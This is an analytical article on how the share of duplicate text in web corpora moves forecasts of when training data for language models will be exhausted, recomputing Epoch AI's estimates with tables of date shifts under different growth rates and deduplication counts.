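The middle column fits forecasts based on computing power, such as Epoch AI's 2024 report on scaling through 2030.

A small error in the assumed duplicate share moves the exhaustion date more when the share is high. At the 2024 growth rate, raising the share from 0 to 5% makes the date about three weeks earlier, but raising it from 85% to 90% makes it almost six months earlier, because that removes a third of the remaining text.

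The faster training datasets grow, the less the assumed duplicate share moves the exhaustion date. At the 3.7-fold yearly growth in Epoch AI's running table, a 50% duplicate share brings the date forward by half a year compared with no duplicates, and a 90% share brings it forward by 1.8 years.

### A growing stock and slower demand

New text makes the shift slightly larger because training sets catch up with the stock more slowly. Villalobos and colleagues assume that the stock grows by 0 to 10% a year, and the midpoint, 5%, is 0.02 orders of magnitude a year. Slower growth in demand has a much stronger effect. The largest published training sets grew by about 50% a year between April 2024 and September 2026, or 0.18 orders of magnitude a year, which is less than half the forecast rate.

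| Duplicate share | 2024 rate, stock grows 5% | Doubling each year, stock grows 5% | 2022 rate, stock grows 5% | 50% a year, fixed stock | 50% a year, stock grows 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.9 | 1.0 |
| 50% | 0.8 | 1.1 | 1.5 | 1.7 | 1.9 |
| 75% | 1.7 | 2.2 | 2.9 | 3.4 | 3.9 |
| 90% | 2.8 | 3.6 | 4.8 | 5.7 | 6.5 |

Some of a stock's apparent growth may be copies. In the archive of German academic websites that *RefinedGAW* describes, 49.4% of the text from PDF files in the February 2013 crawl was new to the archive, but only 8.3% in the June 2025 crawl. A forecaster who counted all the PDF text in the 2025 crawl as an addition to the stock would overstate the new text twelvefold. This error would have little effect on the exhaustion date. Growth of 5% a year delays the 2024 forecast by only 0.2 years, so the date would move 0.2 years earlier if all of that growth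 were copies.

Copies in training sets could delay exhaustion more if their share rises over time. If it rose as steeply as in Fang and colleagues' dataset, the distinct text in them would grow by only a factor of 1.6 a year. Starting from Llama 3's 15 trillion tokens, distinct text would reach Epoch AI's effective stock in 2031 instead of 2028.

Recent models also suggest that training sets are growing slowly. According to The Decoder's *As agentic AI pushes rivals to raise prices and cap usage*, DeepSeek trained its 2026 model V4-Pro on 33 trillion tokens, slightly fewer than the 36 trillion Alibaba used for Qwen3 in April 2025, though more than twice the 15 trillion DeepSeek used for V3 in December 2024. DeepSeek also filtered its web data to remove "batched auto-generated and templated content", a common source of near-copies, which should bring q closer to 1.

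If training sets stopped growing, the formula would no longer give an exhaustion date, because developers would never use up the stock. A smaller stock would still leave less unused text.

### Checking the formula against Epoch AI's own figures

Villalobos and colleagues mention several changes to the stock or to demand, and say roughly how far each would move the date. None of them concerns duplicates, but the arithmetic is the same:

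| Change | Factor | Shift at the 2024 rate | Shift at a doubling each year | Published shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Add instant messages | Stock × 1.5 | 0.5 years later | 0.6 years later | Less than a year later |
| Add closed platforms and messages to the indexed web | Stock × 3 | 1.3 years later | 1.6 years later | About a year and a half later |
| Add closed platforms only | Stock × 2.5 | 1.0 years later | 1.3 years later | "A couple years" later |
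| Overtrain by 5 times | Demand × 2.2 | 0.9 years earlier | 1.2 years earlier | About a year earlier |
| Overtrain by 100 times | Demand × 10 | 2.6 years earlier | 3.3 years earlier | 2025 instead of 2028 |

Four of the five agree. The exception is the text on closed platforms such as Facebook and Instagram, which Villalobos and colleagues estimate at 760 trillion tokens. Adding that to the 510 trillion on the indexed web multiplies the stock by 2.5, which delays the exhaustion date by about a year, not the "couple years" they give. Their "couple years" also conflicts with their own figure of a year and a half for closed platforms and messages combined. The 760 trillion is an average of estimates from four platforms, and only the highest, 3,000 trillion, would delay the date by two years.

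The formula also fits their remark that if the stock grew by 20% a year instead of 10%, it would be 0.4 orders of magnitude larger after ten years. The difference is 10 × (log10(1.2) − log10(1.1)), or about 0.38 orders of magnitude, which is also the amount training sets grow in a year.

In its 2024 report on scaling through 2030, Epoch AI expects the stock to grow by 7% a year, which would make it about 50% larger by the end of the decade. Epoch AI leaves this growth out of its main discussion because the effect is small. By the formula, a 50% larger stock delays exhaustion by 0.6 years when training sets double annually. A duplicate share of one third brings exhaustion forward by about the same amount, so Epoch AI could by the same standard have treated a moderate duplicate share as a minor correction.

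The formula estimates the shift in the exhaustion date more reliably than the date itself, because an error in the starting size of the stock or the training set affects the date but cancels out of the shift. With the central 2022 values for high-quality text, a stock of 9 trillion words and a largest training set of 2 trillion, the formula gives a date in the second half of 2025, while the published median from the historical trend was mid-2024.

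### The date under each reading of the 2024 estimate

If the effective stock is 395 trillion tokens and training datasets grow from Llama 3's 15 trillion, the formula gives an exhaustion date of January 2028, which matches the published median.

The exhaustion date does not change if the stock already excludes copies, or if the quality factor covers deduplication, since the effective stock is then the same. In the second case, only a different quality factor would move the date. Using RefinedWeb's overall yield of 9% instead of the 20% midpoint would move it to early 2027.

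If the calculation has no step for removing copies, the exhaustion date depends on the assumed duplicate share. A 25% share gives autumn 2027, and a 50% share gives spring 2027. Correcting for duplicates may subtract some text twice, because filters and deduplication often remove the same text. If the overlap were as large as in the OSCAR collection, the corrected date would be half a year too early.

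The same stocks give later dates when the starting point is the top of the range for open-weight models in September 2026, about 40 trillion tokens:

| Duplicate share still in the stock | Effective stock after removal | 2024 forecast | From 40 trillion, growing 2.4-fold a year | From 40 trillion, growing 50% a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 395 trillion | January 2028 | Spring 2029 | Spring 2032 |
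| 25% | 296 trillion | Autumn 2027 | End of 2028 | Summer 2031 |
| 50% | 197 trillion | Spring 2027 | Mid-2028 | Summer 2030 |
| 75% | 99 trillion | Mid-2026 | Autumn 2027 | End of 2028 |
| 90% | 40 trillion | Mid-2025 | September 2026 | September 2026 |

The uncertainty in every one of these dates is far wider than a season. The seasons only make the shifts visible.

In the bottom row, developers would already have used up the text. But a 90% duplicate share is hard to reconcile with other evidence, so it is a doubtful explanation for the stall in published training-set sizes at around 40 trillion tokens. That share would leave only 10 trillion tokens of distinct, good text on the whole indexed web, less than Llama 3's deduplicated training set. Some of that set was code, and Meta may have used text from outside the indexed web, but there is little sign that it had to use all the text available.

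The slowdown in demand since 2025 moves the exhaustion date more than a 50% duplicate share does. If the slow growth continues and the stock contains no duplicates, the slowdown delays exhaustion from 2028 to 2032. A 50% duplicate share would then move the date 1.7 years earlier.

### Lenient and strict counts

The shares that developers have measured in Common Crawl datasets give these shifts at the 2024 growth rate:

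| What deduplication removes | Share removed | Years earlier |
|---|---|---|
| Identical texts within each snapshot, *Olmo 3* | 24% | 0.3 |
| Copies within and between two late-2025 snapshots, *FLUX* | 34% | 0.5 |
| Near-copies within each snapshot, FineWeb | 44% | 0.7 |
| Near-copies at different addresses, estimated from FineWeb | 60% | 1.0 |
| All copies and repeated passages, *Olmo 3* | 78% | 1.7 |
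| Near-copies across all snapshots, FineWeb | 89% | 2.5 |

Switching from the lenient to the strict version of FineWeb moves the date by 1.8 years, but 1.4 of those years come from repeat visits to the same addresses. A forecaster who starts from a count of pages on a single date should leave those 1.4 years out. The 60% row is therefore the most useful strict case for such a forecast, and it moves the date by about one year. That shift is probably still too large for a forecast based on Google's index, because Google has already merged many copies that appear under different addresses.

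The 89% row applies to the raw Common Crawl pool of 240 trillion tokens. A forecast that used this total unadjusted would put the exhaustion date more than two years too late because of duplicates alone.

Starting from the amount of text left after deduplication and filtering avoids having to assume a duplicate share. The strict counts imply 35 to 70 trillion tokens of distinct, usable text on the indexed web. Epoch AI's allowance for training on the same text over several epochs has a midpoint of 3.9, which raises the stock to roughly 140 to 270 trillion effective tokens. The date in the 2024 forecast would then fall between late 2026 and summer 2027, or 0.4 to 1.2 years before the published median. If training sets instead start at 40 trillion tokens, the date would fall in 2028 with 2.4-fold annual growth, or between late 2029 and 2031 with 50% annual growth. Duplication accounts for only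 part of the shift, because the strict counts also apply stricter quality standards.

### If copies stay in as extra epochs

All the shifts so far assume that a forecaster removes the copies and keeps the number of epochs the same. A developer could instead leave the copies in as extra repetitions. Under the repeated-data law of Muennighoff and colleagues, the date moves by these amounts, compared with five passes over an equally large stock without copies:

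| Duplicate share | Copies removed, five epochs | Copies kept, five epochs |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 0.3 years earlier | Less than 0.1 |
| 50% | 0.8 years earlier | 0.2 |
| 75% | 1.6 years earlier | 0.5 |
| 90% | 2.6 years earlier | 1.2 |

At a 50% duplicate share, the effective stock falls by only 14%, which moves the exhaustion date by two months. Most of the ten-month shift in the left column therefore comes from giving up useful repetitions.

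The right-hand column is too optimistic for two reasons. First, it assumes that every text has the same number of copies. If a tenth of the distinct text accounts for all the copies, a 50% duplicate share moves the date by 0.5 years instead of 0.2. Second, the law's constant varies between experiments. With the lowest fitted value, from Lovelace and colleagues' runs on FineWeb with standard settings, a 50% share spread evenly across the texts moves the date by 0.3 years.

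If the best number of epochs also falls as computing power grows, as Lovelace and colleagues found in small models, the left-hand column is the better guide. A 50% duplicate share would then plausibly move the exhaustion date by about two to ten months.

### Duplicates compared with the other uncertainties

The formula puts the other inputs to the 2024 forecast on the same scale. The last column gives the distance between the dates at the two ends of each range, with growth of 0.38 orders of magnitude a year except where growth itself varies:

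| Input | Range | Factor | Years between the ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effective stock | 100 to 1,000 trillion tokens | 10 | 2.6 |
| Yearly growth of training sets | 0.27 to 0.48 orders of magnitude | | 2.3 |
| Quality factor | 10% to 40% | 4 | 1.6 |
| Tokens per parameter in sparse models | 20 to 240 | 3.5 in demand | 1.4 |
| Duplicate share in a count of pages | 0 to 60% | 2.5 | 1.0 |
| English share of the web | 20% to 45% | 2.25 | 0.9 |
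| Overtraining | 1 to 5 times | 2.2 in demand | 0.9 |
| Allowance for several epochs | 3 to 5 times | 1.7 | 0.6 |

Among the assumptions that move the exhaustion date, the duplicate share ranks in the middle. The quality factor matters more, though the two are hard to separate because both discount the same text. Demand for data rises only with the square root of the degree of overtraining, while removing copies cuts the stock in direct proportion. Overtraining by five times therefore has the same effect as a 55% duplicate share, and overtraining by 100 times, which Villalobos and colleagues consider possibly profitable, has the same effect as a 90% share.

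The range for sparse models, which use only some of their parameters for each token, comes from *Slowdown After 2028*, a post on AI scaling. The post suggests that 240 tokens per parameter might be best, so a run of 4 × 10^27 operations in 2026 would call for 400 trillion tokens. That is more than the raw Common Crawl pool and about equal to Epoch AI's effective stock. If this is right, Epoch AI's assumption of 20 tokens per parameter understates demand as much as a 71% duplicate share would overstate supply. At the same ratio of 240, a run of 10^26 operations would call for only about 63 trillion tokens.

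Epoch AI's 2024 scaling report allows for an even wider range. The stock could be as small as 100 trillion tokens if developers use only existing collections such as Common Crawl, or as large as 3,000 trillion if private text is included. If training sets double each year, the exhaustion dates for these two stocks are almost five years apart. Using only existing collections moves the date 2.3 years earlier, as much as an 80% duplicate share would.

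A 50% duplicate share moves the exhaustion date for the 2022 stock of all language data by a year or two, which is little compared with the uncertainty about the stock's size. Estimates of the stock range from 69 to 71,300 trillion words, a factor of about 1,000. At the 2022 growth rate, that range corresponds to a 13-year spread in the exhaustion date, or 15 years if the stock grows by 7% a year. The 90% intervals from Villalobos and colleagues are similarly wide, from 2028 to 2039 with the historical trend and from 2034 to 2048 with the projection based on computing power.

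Exhaustion is also only the start of the slowdown. Villalobos and colleagues estimate that developers could keep improving models for another three to six years by making them larger while training on a fixed stock of 300 trillion tokens, though the gains would shrink each year. Uncertainty about the length of that period affects the date of the eventual plateau more than a moderate duplicate share does.

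### Why duplicates move the median

Any copies left in the stock mean it holds less distinct text than the total count, so correcting for them always makes the exhaustion date earlier, unless the training sets contain copies too. A wide range for the number of web pages does not shift the median date, because the true number could be above or below the central estimate.

If a forecaster thinks duplicate shares of 0, 25% and 50% are equally likely, correcting for duplication makes the exhaustion date 0.4 years earlier on average but barely widens the forecast. If the effective stock is lognormally distributed with a tenfold 90% range, adding independent uncertainty about the duplicate share widens that range to about twelvefold. The corresponding range of dates grows from 2.6 to 2.8 years.

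A shift in the exhaustion date can matter even when it is much smaller than the forecast's uncertainty interval. Moving Epoch AI's entire 2024 forecast 0.8 years earlier leaves its 80% interval six years wide but raises the chance of exhaustion before 2028 from 50% to about 60%.

Other errors also have a fixed direction, and correcting some of them would move the date later. A count of indexed pages leaves out text that people post on closed platforms, and counting web pages alone leaves out images and video. In *AI in 2030*, Epoch AI estimates that images, video and audio might increase the public data stock tenfold or more, if models can learn as much from them as the conversion into tokens implies. A tenfold increase would offset a 90% duplicate share. A forecast for public human-written text doesn't cover these sources, but they matter to anyone who uses the date to predict when AI progress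 will slow.

### The narrow high-quality stock of 2022

A duplicate share has the greatest effect on a forecast with a narrow range and little time left. The 2022 forecast for high-quality text had both:

| Stock | Range | Width in orders of magnitude | Halving the stock, as a share of the width |
|---|---|---|---|
| All language data, 2022 | 69 to 71,300 trillion words | 3.0 | 10% |
| Effective stock, 2024 | 100 to 1,000 trillion tokens | 1.0 | 30% |
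| High-quality text, 2022 | 4.6 to 17 trillion words | 0.57 | 53% |

Using the historical trend, Villalobos and colleagues projected that high-quality text would run out in mid-2024, with a 90% interval from mid-2023 to late 2025. Halving the stock would have made the median date 1.3 years earlier, moving it to early 2023, before the interval began. Their projection based on computing power had a median of early 2024, which the same shift would have moved to October 2022, the month for which they gave the size of the largest training sets.

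Slow growth added to the exposure. At the 2022 rate, the same duplicate share cost two thirds more time than at the 2024 rate.

Mirrors and syndicated articles could not inflate the web portion of the estimate, because Villalobos and colleagues inferred it from a ratio. The books, papers and code that they counted may or may not have included copies, but any copies would have inflated the total. If a quarter of the counted text consisted of copies, the total was a third too high and the date about half a year too late.

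The 2022 forecast's larger error was to underestimate the stock of usable text. Llama 3 was trained on 15 trillion tokens, or about 12 trillion words, which is more than the forecast's central estimate of 9 trillion words for all high-quality text. Qwen3 was trained on 36 trillion tokens, or about 29 trillion words, well above the top of the forecast's range. Developers had found much more usable text on the web than the 2022 definition of high quality allowed for. Epoch AI later increased its estimate of the stock fivefold, which delays exhaustion by three years at the 2022 growth rate. A 50% duplicate share would have brought the date forward by less than half that.
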